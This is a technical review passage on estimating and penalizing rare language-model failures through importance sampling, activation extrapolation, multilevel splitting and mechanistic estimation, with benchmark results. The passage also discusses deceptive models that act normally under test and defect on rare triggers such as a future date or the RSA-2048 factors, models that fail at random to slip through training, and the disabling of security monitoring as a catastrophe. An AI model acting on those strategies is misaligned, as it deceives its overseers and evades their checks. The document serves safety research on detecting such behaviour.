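
This keeps the definition simple but hides whether failures come from particular prompts or from random sampling. A failure rate of one in a million may mean that one prompt in a million always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure once in a million runs. If every prompt can fail this way, a user who submits the same harmless prompt a million times has a 63 percent chance of seeing a failure. A developer who tests the model by always choosing the most likely token, then deploys it with sampling, may miss such failures completely.

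### Wu and Hilton's eight distributions

The simplest procedure is to draw each token independently. Wu and Hilton built eight distributions this way to test their estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted an output as a failure if the model's top-scoring next token was a specific token chosen in advance.

| Name | Tokens | How the prompts are made |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Pieces of random hexadecimal strings |
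| camel | 33 | Capitalized pieces of names, as often as they occur in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Tokens as often as they occur in Python code, with a colon at the end |
| if | 34 | The same Python tokens, with "if" at the start |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | Words and punctuation as often as they occur in English |
| spanish | 25 | Words and word pieces as often as they occur in Spanish |
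| icl | 29 | A list such as "A for American R for Return", with random words for set letters and a random letter at the end |

Some positions always hold the same token, such as a colon. This is compatible with independence because a token can have probability 1. The Alignment Research Center notes that all prompts from any one of these distributions have the same number of tokens.

Independence was convenient because the probability of a prompt is then the product of the token probabilities at each position. One of Wu and Hilton's estimators changes these probabilities separately at each position, so it can't be defined without independence. Another replaces one token at a time and only needs the probabilities of the old and new tokens. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and kept the other four for the final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.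 But the best estimator varied between distributions. One did better on hex and icl, and another did better on spanish. Good results on one distribution are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on another.

Sampling tokens independently is also unrealistic. One sample from the English distribution includes the words "is invent School not found from", which have roughly the right frequencies but no grammar. Phrases also become far too rare. Suppose each of three tokens makes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. Under independence, they appear in sequence at one position in $10^{12}$. If they form a stock phrase that really begins at one position in ten million, the independent distribution underestimates the frequency of the phrase, and of any failure it triggers, by a factor of 100,000. Wu and Hilton list the restriction to independent tokens among the main limitations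 of their experiments and suggest that a separate generative model could write the prompts instead.

### Real traffic, generated prompts and red teams

Developers can avoid unrealistic prompts by using logged user traffic. If a developer uses the log itself as the distribution, they can calculate the failure rate by simply running every prompt and counting the failures, since the log is a finite list. As Alignment Research Center points out, this doesn't help with adversarial training, because if nobody has found a failing prompt, the failure rate on every available list is zero.

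The developer therefore has to use the log to infer a wider distribution that also covers prompts nobody has sent yet. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses how this might work. In its simplest example, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown mean. The developer estimates the mean from $T$ logged inputs, then calculates the model's average output over the whole fitted curve. The squared error falls as $1/T$, the same rate as when averaging the model's outputs on the logged inputs, but it is smaller by a constant factor. Prompts are much harder to model than single numbers, and the Center had spent very little time on the problem when the piece was written.

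This approach uses samples to learn about users, but does not rely on them to learn how the model behaves. The Center argues that training has heavily optimized the model to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world in that way. That argument seems right for estimating how often people ask for homework help. It is less convincing for attackers, who change their prompts once they learn what the developer has tested. A log collected before a new jailbreak spreads also won't include it.

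A generative model can produce realistic prompts that are not in any log. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that one can treat the generator and the tested model as a single network, in which the generator turns random bits into a structured input and the tested model processes it. In principle, an estimator built for uniformly random bits can then be applied to the combined network. If the generator is a language model, it also provides the probability of any prompt, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. In theory, this probability is above zero for every possible prompt. Developers often discard unlikely tokens at each step to make sampled text more coherent, but that reduces the probability of many strange prompts to exactly zero, and some of those prompts may be important to test.

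A red team can also serve as the base distribution. An automated one works well because it is a program that turns random numbers into attacks. Alignment Research Center includes programs that use other AI systems to modify training inputs, and the paraphrasers in the previous section would be another example. A human red team is harder to use because nobody can write down the distribution of its attacks, only sample from it. With either kind of red team, a low $p$ is little evidence about how the model would handle attackers with different habits.

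### From the base distribution to deployment

Let $U$ be the distribution of prompts in actual use, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, $F(x)$ is 0 or 1. Suppose no prompt is more than $K$ times as likely in deployment as under $D$, so that $U(x)\le K\,D(x)$ for every $x$. The bound that linked two paraphrasers then also links $D$ to deployment:

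$$p_U=\sum_x U(x)F(x)\;\le\;\sum_x K\,D(x)F(x)=K\,p_D.$$

The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most $K$ times the rate under the base distribution. To keep the deployed rate below a target, the developer has to bring $p_D$ below that target divided by $K$. As with the paraphrasers, $K$ is infinite if $D$ never produces a prompt that users send.

In the three-token example, $D$ chose 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a prompt contained the trigger with probability $1.4\times10^{-13}$. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 deployed prompts contains the trigger, perhaps because somebody has published it, and that everything else about the prompts stays as random as before. Each prompt with the trigger has become more likely by the same factor,

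$$K=\frac{10^{-3}}{1.44\times10^{-13}}\approx7\times10^{9}.$$

For a deployed failure rate below $10^{-6}$, the rate under $D$ must be below

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{7\times10^{9}}\approx1.4\times10^{-16}.$$

A model that fails whenever the trigger appears exceeds this limit by a factor of 1,000, so training has to remove 99.9 percent of those failures to meet it. Confirming this by random sampling would require about $2\times10^{16}$ prompts without a failure, which would take about 57,000 years at a billion prompts a day.

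The bound gets much worse if users copy a single text. Suppose one exact prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 deployed prompts. Its probability under $D$ was about $10^{-94}$, so $K$ is about $10^{91}$, and $p_D$ would have to be below $10^{-97}$. For a model that always picks its top-scoring token, the only such rate possible is zero, because a single failing prompt adds about $10^{-94}$ to $p_D$. The bound then requires that the model never fail anywhere in the region, as a worst-case penalty does.

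This requirement is often too pessimistic. If the copied prompt contains the three-token trigger and the model fails on every prompt with that trigger, the failure rate rises from $1.4\times10^{-13}$ to $10^{-3}$, again a factor of $7\times10^9$. The larger $K$ covers the case where the model fails only on this prompt. A developer who knows that failures depend only on some feature of the prompt can calculate $K$ from how common that feature is under $D$ and in deployment. But showing that failures depend only on that feature requires an argument about the model's internals, since the bound includes no assumption about which prompts fail.

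Long prompts make $K$ enormous even when $D$ is a good generative model. Suppose a language model's average loss on real traffic, measured in natural logarithms, is 0.1 per token higher than that of a perfect model of the traffic. For prompts of $n$ tokens, the average of $\ln(U/D)$ over deployed prompts is then $0.1n$. The maximum can't be lower than the average, so

$$K\ge e^{0.1n}.$$

For 20 tokens this gives 7.4, but for 2,000 tokens it gives about $7\times10^{86}$.

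Two adjustments can reduce $K$. The developer can leave out a set of prompts that together make up at most a share $\delta$ of deployment, and use the largest ratio among the rest as $K$. The deployed failure rate is then at most $K\,p_D+\delta$, because failures on the omitted prompts add at most $\delta$. The developer can also mix several distributions. If $D$ picks one of four procedures with equal probability, each prompt is at least a quarter as likely as under the procedure that produces it most often. So mixing random tokens, fitted traffic, generated prompts and an automated red team raises $K$ by at most a factor of four over the best of them, and may lower it substantially when each covers prompts that the others rarely produce. The failure rate under the mixture is the average of the four rates, so the developer can estimate each one separately.

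### Wide distributions and models that wait

A model may behave well in training and badly once it recognizes that it has been deployed. To detect this, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. This makes the bound's $K$ finite but does not determine its size.

Hilton illustrates the problem with a model that checks the date and behaves normally unless the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. A red team could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might detect that other details don't fit, such as the president's name. Hilton would randomize that name and the other details in the hope that some combination would pass the model's check, without the developer needing to know which one.

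Suppose the model checks ten details, and the developer draws each from 100 candidates, one of which is right. The correct combination has a probability of $10^{-20}$. In 2032, practically every real prompt would be consistent with the date, so a model that fails when all ten details are right would have $p_D=10^{-20}$ but a deployed failure rate near 1. An estimator would have to detect a probability far below $10^{-9}$, the lower end of the range Wu and Hilton tested.

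The estimator wouldn't have to measure that probability accurately, though. It would only have to detect that there are conditions under which the model deliberately takes catastrophic actions. The Alignment Research Center argues that such actions are too complex for a model to take by chance, so a model that takes them deliberately, even under rare conditions, will have a much higher failure rate than a harmless one. Even a deceptive model that almost always recognizes a test will probably misjudge some inputs.

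This works only if harmless models practically never meet the definition of failure. In the 2032 example, their rate of accidental failures and false alarms must be well below $10^{-20}$. If the failure were an insulting reply, a harmless model would surely exceed that rate, because a wide distribution is full of gibberish that can lead to almost any answer. A better candidate is a long, working series of commands that disables a company's security monitoring. The need for such a low rate explains why Wu and Hilton define catastrophe so strictly for wide distributions.

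The Alignment Research Center also considers a model that misbehaves at random, without looking for clues. It does this rarely enough to get through training but often enough to fail at some point in a long deployment. Widening the input distribution makes no difference, because the failure rate is the same on every prompt. The developer has to estimate the chance of failure that comes from the model's own sampling.

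A trigger can also be so rare that including it in a wide distribution makes no practical difference. Each prime factor of RSA-2048 has about 309 digits, so a random string of that length matches one of them with a probability of around $10^{-309}$. A probability penalty would be just as small and have no practical effect on training. The critique *ARC's research agenda* makes the same objection, that a strategic model can wait for an astronomically rare trigger such as the correct factors.

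The Center accepts that wider distributions and better red teams won't catch every case. A deceptive model might expect a particular input that its developers don't know about or can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle or a future event it has predicted. The Center hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the model does and to include the model's expectations in the estimate, but it has no method for this yet.

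Hilton partly solves the problem by defining the distribution implicitly. "Inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros" is precise even if nobody can produce an example. Similarly, "ordinary news reports that contain the factors of RSA-2048" gives the trigger a probability of 1. Nobody can sample from this distribution today, so the estimator would have to work from the description and the model's internals. The developer also has to think of RSA-2048 first, because a model triggered by the solution to a different puzzle would pass.

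### Optimizing the distribution against the model

Instead of guessing which distribution might reveal a failure, a developer can have an adversary search for one. Alignment Research Center described such a scheme in 2025. It optimizes $D$ to raise the expected output of the failure detector, and at the same time trains the model to lower it:

$$\min_M\;\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

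An adversary can improve a distribution gradually, which is the advantage over searching for a single prompt. A 20-token prompt with two of the three trigger tokens in place causes no more failures than one with none, so a search based only on the detector's output can't distinguish them. But if the adversary doubles the probability of the first trigger token at the first position of a distribution, the failure rate changes. The trigger can start at 18 positions, and this doubles its probability at one of them, so the failure rate rises by 1/18, or 5.6 percent. With an estimator accurate enough to detect such changes in a probability of $10^{-13}$, the adversary could find the right tokens one at a time.

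If the adversary can choose any distribution, however, it does best by putting all the probability on one failing prompt. The expected value is then 1 if the model fails anywhere at all, and the scheme turns into the ordinary search for failing inputs, with the worst-case penalty's disregard for how likely they are. So the adversary needs a limit on how far it can move away from a reference distribution $D_0$. One option is to subtract a cost:

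$$\max_D\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]-T\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ln\frac{D(x)}{D_0(x)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The expectation after $T$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $D$ differs from $D_0$. Wu and Hilton give the solution to problems of this form, which they use in their estimators. Here it is

$$D(x)\propto D_0(x)\,e^{C(M(x))/T}.$$

The solution multiplies the weight of every failing prompt by $e^{1/T}$, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. No prompt can become more than $e^{1/T}$ times as likely as it was before, so choosing $T$ puts an upper limit on $K$.

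For the three-token trigger, with uniformly random tokens as $D_0$, the effect of $T$ is dramatic:

| $T$ | Largest increase for any prompt | Share of prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 3 in a billion |
| 0.044 | $7\times10^{9}$ times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.02 | $7\times10^{12}$ times | nearly all |

At $T=0.1$, the adversary hardly affects training, while at $T=0.044$ it reproduces the deployment in which 1 in 1,000 prompts contained the trigger. At $T=0.02$, the trigger's frequency rises by a factor far below $e^{1/T}$ because the trigger ends up in nearly every prompt. A developer who can estimate how much more common a failing prompt might become in deployment can set $T$ accordingly. The optimal distribution also keeps failing prompts in the same proportions to one another as under $D_0$, so training doesn't concentrate on whichever failure a search finds first.

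These figures describe the exact optimum, which nobody can compute without knowing which prompts fail. A real adversary has to use a simpler family of distributions. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a multivariate Gaussian over a network's inputs. The adversary picks the mean and covariance that maximize the estimated probability of failure, and training then lowers that probability. The adversary needs limits here too, because without a minimum variance the Gaussian could shrink to a single point and become an ordinary adversarial example. For a language model, whose inputs would have to be token embeddings, the adversary could also move the Gaussian to vectors that correspond to no text.

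A family that is too simple may leave out important distributions. Alignment Research Center says the family must be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, because training should remove a model's reaction to the factors of RSA-2048 even if the developer cannot find them. This flexibility conflicts with a tight limit on divergence. Relative to random digits, a distribution whose texts always contain one of the factors has a divergence of about 710, compared with about 30 for the three-token trigger. At any $T$ above roughly 0.0014, the divergence penalty would exceed the adversary's gain from the failures. The developer can start from a reference distribution that already includes texts with the factors, or lower $T$, but a $T$ that low would also let the adversary pursue a vast number of other inputs that will never occur.

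The adversary will also exploit errors in the estimator, because an overestimated failure rate rewards it as much as a truly high one. Since the distribution changes throughout training, a falling estimate may only mean that the adversary has stopped finding distributions with high failure rates. To measure progress, the developer should also estimate the failure rate on a separate distribution that stays fixed from the start.

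## Estimating a rare failure's probability and training against the estimate

A probability penalty lowers an estimate of $p$, the probability that the model fails on a prompt from the base distribution. Random sampling gives an estimate of zero for almost every failure rare enough to matter here, and training cannot lower that estimate further. Researchers have tried two alternatives. One draws prompts from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. The other extrapolates from the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, without finding any failure.

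### Importance sampling

Statisticians call the correction method importance sampling. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of a prompt under the base distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the other one. Then

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

The program draws prompts from $Q$ and runs the model on them. Each prompt $x$ that causes a failure scores $D(x)/Q(x)$, every other prompt scores zero, and the estimate is the average score. Suppose the model fails on one prompt in a billion under $D$, and $Q$ makes every failing prompt 100 million times as likely. About one draw in ten is then a failure, with a score of $10^{-8}$. A thousand draws give around 100 failures, so the estimate is about $100\times10^{-8}/1000=10^{-9}$.

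This estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ gives every failing prompt some probability. A single estimate can be far too low if $Q$ almost never draws some failing prompts. The ideal $Q$ would draw only failing prompts, in the same proportions as under $D$. Every weight would then equal $p$, and one draw would be enough. But building this distribution would require knowing which prompts fail.

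Wu and Hilton approximate it in two ways. In their experiments, a failure means that one chosen target token gets the top score. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately:

1. Draw 256 prompts, at first from the base distribution.
2. For each position $i$ and each token $v$, use the gradient to predict how much putting $v$ at position $i$ would raise the target's score. Average these predictions over the prompts, and call the result $g_i(v)$.
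3. Make helpful tokens more likely by setting $Q_i(v)\propto D_i(v)\,e^{g_i(v)/T}$.
4. Draw the next 256 prompts from $Q$ and repeat, using a moving average of the predictions.

After 256 rounds, the program averages the importance sampling estimates from all of them. As before, a smaller $T$ moves $Q$ further from $D$.

ITGIS cannot represent a condition such as "the last two tokens must match", because it chooses each token without regard to the others. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the target's score $s(x)$ on the whole prompt instead:

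$$Q(x)\propto D(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}.$$

The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the prompts. At each step it picks a position and proposes a replacement token, favoring those that the gradient predicts will raise the score. It then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to $Q$ in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from GCG, the suffix search, but MHIS sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score because it has to sample prompts in proportion to $Q$, not just find the highest-scoring one.

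Both methods need a score that increases as prompts get closer to the trigger. If the score stays flat until all three tokens of the hypothetical trigger are in place, the gradient at ordinary prompts contains no information about the trigger, so the search would almost certainly find nothing and return an estimate of zero.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

The extrapolation methods run the model on random prompts from $D$ and fit a distribution to the results. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records the target token's score minus the highest score for each prompt. It fits a normal distribution to these differences and calculates the probability that the difference reaches zero, where the target would have the highest score. If the average difference is $-12$ and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the average, and the probability of reaching it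 is about $10^{-9}$. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula and treated the method mainly as a baseline.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model computes its output scores. It whitens these activations, meaning it rescales them so that they have the same variance in every direction. It then finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, which is the most likely such activation if whitened activations are normally distributed. QLD splits every sampled activation into a part $a$ along this vector and a remainder $b$, then pairs every $a$ with every $b$.

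In this invented example, $b$ is also a single number. The target token beats one rival when $a\ge2$ and another when $b\ge0$, so the shortest vector that produces it is $(2,0)$, which points along $a$. Four random prompts give the activations $(-3,1)$, $(-1,-3)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance (5 rather than 1, to keep the numbers whole). None of the four activations produces the target. The table shows what the model would output for all 16 pairs of an $a$ value and a $b$ value, with the real activations on the diagonal.

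| | $b=1$ | $b=-3$ | $b=3$ | $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-3$ | other (real) | other | other | other |
| $a=-1$ | other | other (real) | other | other |
| $a=1$ | other | other | other (real) | other |
| $a=3$ | target | other | target | other (real) |

Two of the 16 pairs produce the target, so QLD estimates its probability at one in eight, although the model never produced it in four runs. The estimate is correct if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If the network never combines $a=3$ with a positive $b$, the true probability is zero.

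Taking $n$ samples gives $n^2$ pairs, and sorting the values of $a$ lets the program count the successful pairs without checking each one. QLD gets about 4.3 billion pairs from 65,536 samples. How much this helps depends on how much $a$ and $b$ each contribute to the outcome. If $a$ alone decides it, an event with probability $p = 10^{-9}$ still takes about a billion samples to detect. If they contribute equally, about 32,000 are enough. In Wu and Hilton's example, where one part matters twice as much as the other, the number needed is around $p^{-5/9}$, or 100,000.

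Extrapolation also has practical advantages. QLD can reuse the same activations for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need a separate search for each. The Alignment Research Center points out that QLD and GLD also work unchanged with any input distribution one can sample from.

### Input search against extrapolation

Wu and Hilton tested the four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and 512 numbers in each activation. For each model and each of their eight input distributions, they ran $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, random prompts to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model runs per estimate, so random sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

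They scored an estimate $\hat p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

which is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The table gives the average losses, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
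| One constant estimate for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for inputs beat extrapolation at every model size. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two. Wu and Hilton suspect that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. GLD hardly improved on the constant. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than the input searches. Its remaining error must come largely from treating $a$ and $b$ as independent, because a poor split between them would matter less as the sample grew.

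These losses depend on a correction that a developer could not make in practice. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate $\hat p$ with $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss, which requires knowing the true probabilities of other targets. The correction turns every zero into the positive number $b$. This helps the input searches most, because they return zero when they find no failure.

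### Splitting the search into levels

Parulekar and Liu removed the correction and added a method that searches among activations instead of prompts. They call it Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. If $s$ is the target's lead over the best other token and $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ are rising levels, then

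$$\Pr(s\ge0)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\times\Pr(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect 65,536 activations from random prompts, whiten them, and describe them by a simple formula with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations and compute $s$ for each.
3. Set the next level so that about 40 percent of the activations reach it. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
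4. Move each copy by a random walk of 900 steps that favors activations likely under the formula and rejects any step below the level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions.

Since $0.4^{23}$ is about $7\times10^{-10}$, some 23 levels are enough to reach one in a billion.

Parulekar and Liu used the same models, distributions and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. Their scoring rule is

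$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

multiplied by $p^{\alpha-2}$ so that rare and less rare targets count about equally. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too high costs about as much as one ten times too low. Larger values of $\alpha$ punish underestimates more, and $\alpha=2$ with $\varepsilon=0$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

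| Method | $\alpha=1.5$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha=2$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Without the correction, extrapolation beats the input searches everywhere. For the rarest targets, ITGIS and MHIS often found no failing prompt and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had worsened its results, so the two tables do not test exactly the same program. Still, Wu and Hilton's ranking probably depended heavily on a correction that requires knowing the true probabilities in advance.

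The best extrapolation method depends on the scoring rule. GA-AMLS scores best or ties for best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. QLD scores best when underestimates are penalized more, because it usually overestimates, most strongly for the rarest events. GA-AMLS's advantage under equal penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. At a true probability of $10^{-9}$, the $2^{32}$ reference runs contain only about four hits, so the reference value has a relative error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, although it kept its lead when they gave rarer events more weight.

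Someone deciding whether to release a model may prefer an overestimate. For training, the estimate needs to fall when the true probability falls, which neither table measures. An estimator that is always ten times too high would work well, because a penalty on the logarithm of its estimate has the same slope as a penalty on the logarithm of the true probability. An estimator that ignores some kinds of failure would not work well, even if it were accurate on average.

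GA-AMLS can be wrong because it estimates a probability under the distribution fitted in its first step, which may not match the activations that real prompts produce. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets from the hexadecimal prompts, where the method did worst, by counting how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share was 8 percent with their usual distribution and 92 percent with a bell curve, which has much thinner tails. It fell to zero with a version of the usual distribution that lets extreme values occur together in several directions. The random walk seemed to work, so the shape of the fitted distribution was the likelier cause of the low estimates. The method also took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, which would be a serious obstacle if training had to repeat the estimate at every step.

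### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In all of these experiments, the model always picks its top-scoring token. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer when it samples its tokens. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always picked the top token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which refused most reliably, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. These are small models, so the rates may differ for the largest current systems.

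To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model as $Q$. They compute the average activation on harmful examples and subtract the average on safe ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream makes harmful answers more likely. If $y$ is an answer to a prompt $x$, each harmful answer gets the weight

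$$\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This ratio can vary widely over a long answer, since every token multiplies it by a new factor. One remedy is to let the unsafe model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. The factors for the later tokens are then the same in both probabilities and cancel, so only the opening affects the weight. Another remedy is to mix the two models' probabilities for each token. The program sets the strength of the added vector, the length of the opening and the mixture by testing many combinations on a tenth of the requests.

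Most of the estimates from 1,000 answers agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. The events in Wu and Hilton's experiments were much rarer than that. Harmless rewordings of a prompt changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt doesn't apply to its whole paraphrase class.

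To estimate the risk in deployment from single prompts, researchers have to predict how bad the worst of many untested prompts will be. According to Parulekar and Liu, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures how likely each query in an evaluation set is to produce the unwanted behavior, then uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows at the scale of deployment. Angell and colleagues apply the same theory to their own estimates and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

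Such forecasts extend a trend among the tested queries, so they suit a model whose risk rises gradually from ordinary requests to provocative ones. They will miss a backdoor that responds only to a trigger absent from the tested queries, because that backdoor doesn't affect the trend.

### What each estimate becomes as a penalty

A developer could try to lower $p$ by gradient descent on an estimate of it. For importance sampling, let $f(x)$ be the model's probability of failing on prompt $x$, which changes smoothly with the weights, and let $w_i=D(x_i)/Q(x_i)$. The estimate from $k$ prompts is $\hat p=\frac1k\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$. It helps to penalize $\ln\hat p$, because a tenfold reduction then counts as much at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. With the sampled prompts held fixed, the gradient is

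$$\nabla\ln\hat p=\frac{\sum_i w_i f(x_i)\,\nabla\ln f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i f(x_i)}.$$

This gradient is a weighted average of the gradients on individual prompts, and prompts on which the model hardly ever fails get almost no weight. The developer is therefore training on the failures that the search found, with more weight on those that are more likely under the base distribution. Wu and Hilton also conclude that penalizing an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. So this version of the probability penalty is an example-level penalty in practice, even though it is defined over a whole distribution. The same goes for penalizing harmful answers found with an unsafe copy of the model, and in either case the developer has nothing to train on if the search finds no failures.

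Training can penalize an extrapolated estimate before anyone finds a failure. In the example with four activations, training would reduce the share of pairs that produce the target, even though no prompt had produced it. QLD counts pairs, so a developer would first have to replace the count with something smooth, such as the average probability of the target over all pairs. GLD is already smooth, and training can lower it by pushing the average difference further below zero or by reducing its spread. Latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters activations directly, also works without a failing prompt.

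But QLD and GLD can only extrapolate from what varies among ordinary prompts. To detect the three-token trigger, which has a probability of $1.4\times10^{-13}$, QLD would need about 2.7 million samples under ideal conditions, and those conditions probably wouldn't hold. If the three tokens act as a switch in the network, the switch is off in every sampled prompt, and recombining the activations from those prompts will not turn it on. The methods may still return a positive estimate, but it would measure how easily ordinary variation could produce the failure. Training could reduce that estimate to almost zero without changing the switch.

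None of the papers on these estimators reports training a language model to lower its estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton propose such training as a use for better methods, while Parulekar and Liu call their method "diagnostic rather than defensive". The experiments therefore show how well several estimators estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers, but not how this training would affect a language model.

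### Deducing the probability from the network's structure

Extrapolating from samples is only one way to estimate a failure's probability without searching for the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash would take more computation than anyone has. But the hash behaves like 256 random bits, so the probability of any particular output is about $2^{-256}$. The same reasoning gave the earlier figure of one in $10^{24}$ for Redwood's SHA-256 condition. Both estimates come from knowing how SHA-256 works. QLD and GLD would not find the Redwood figure by fitting the last layer's activations, because without a qualifying input those activations would contain no sign of the condition.

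Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to use such knowledge. Suppose that analyzing a model shows that a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Random sampling would need around $10^{18}$ inputs to measure this. Measuring each condition separately takes only about a million.

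The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same inputs satisfy all three, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal the mistake. Eric therefore specifies that the independence, apart from small random variation, must follow from an understanding of the model, the failure detector and the input distribution. Seeing no overlap in a sample would be much weaker evidence, because a million inputs would usually contain no overlap even if the true rate were one in ten million.

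The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it deduces the probability from the network's structure. A mechanistic estimator may run the network on a hundred inputs and get the same output each time, but it would not extend that result to untested inputs without an explanation for it. This could matter for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Humans would not have to understand the explanation. Eric expects it to be a formal object, possibly as large as the network, that another algorithm builds during training and passes to the estimator. Even if this doubled the cost of training, he would consider the extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

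In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) built a working version for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), much simpler networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple function to each number. (Hilton's earlier co-author was Gabriel Wu.) They estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, without running the network on any input.

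Their method carries a description of the activations from layer to layer. The simplest description is each activation's average, and more detailed ones add variances, correlations between pairs, and higher-order terms for how the activations differ from a bell curve. These quantities are called cumulants. A matrix multiplication changes them by an exact formula, and the simple function between layers changes them by an approximate one. For instance, if a number $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the function replaces negative values with zero, the average result is

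$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399.$$

Ten thousand random draws would still leave a typical error of about 0.006, while the formula gives the answer immediately.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, the method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, across amounts spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases its squared error was more than 100 times smaller. In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, its advantage grows in proportion to the width of the network. Wu and colleagues also found that its advantage over sampling increased as the events became rarer. The estimate is differentiable, and they used it to train one network to imitate a random network of a different width, which shows that gradient descent on such an estimate can work in a simple setting.

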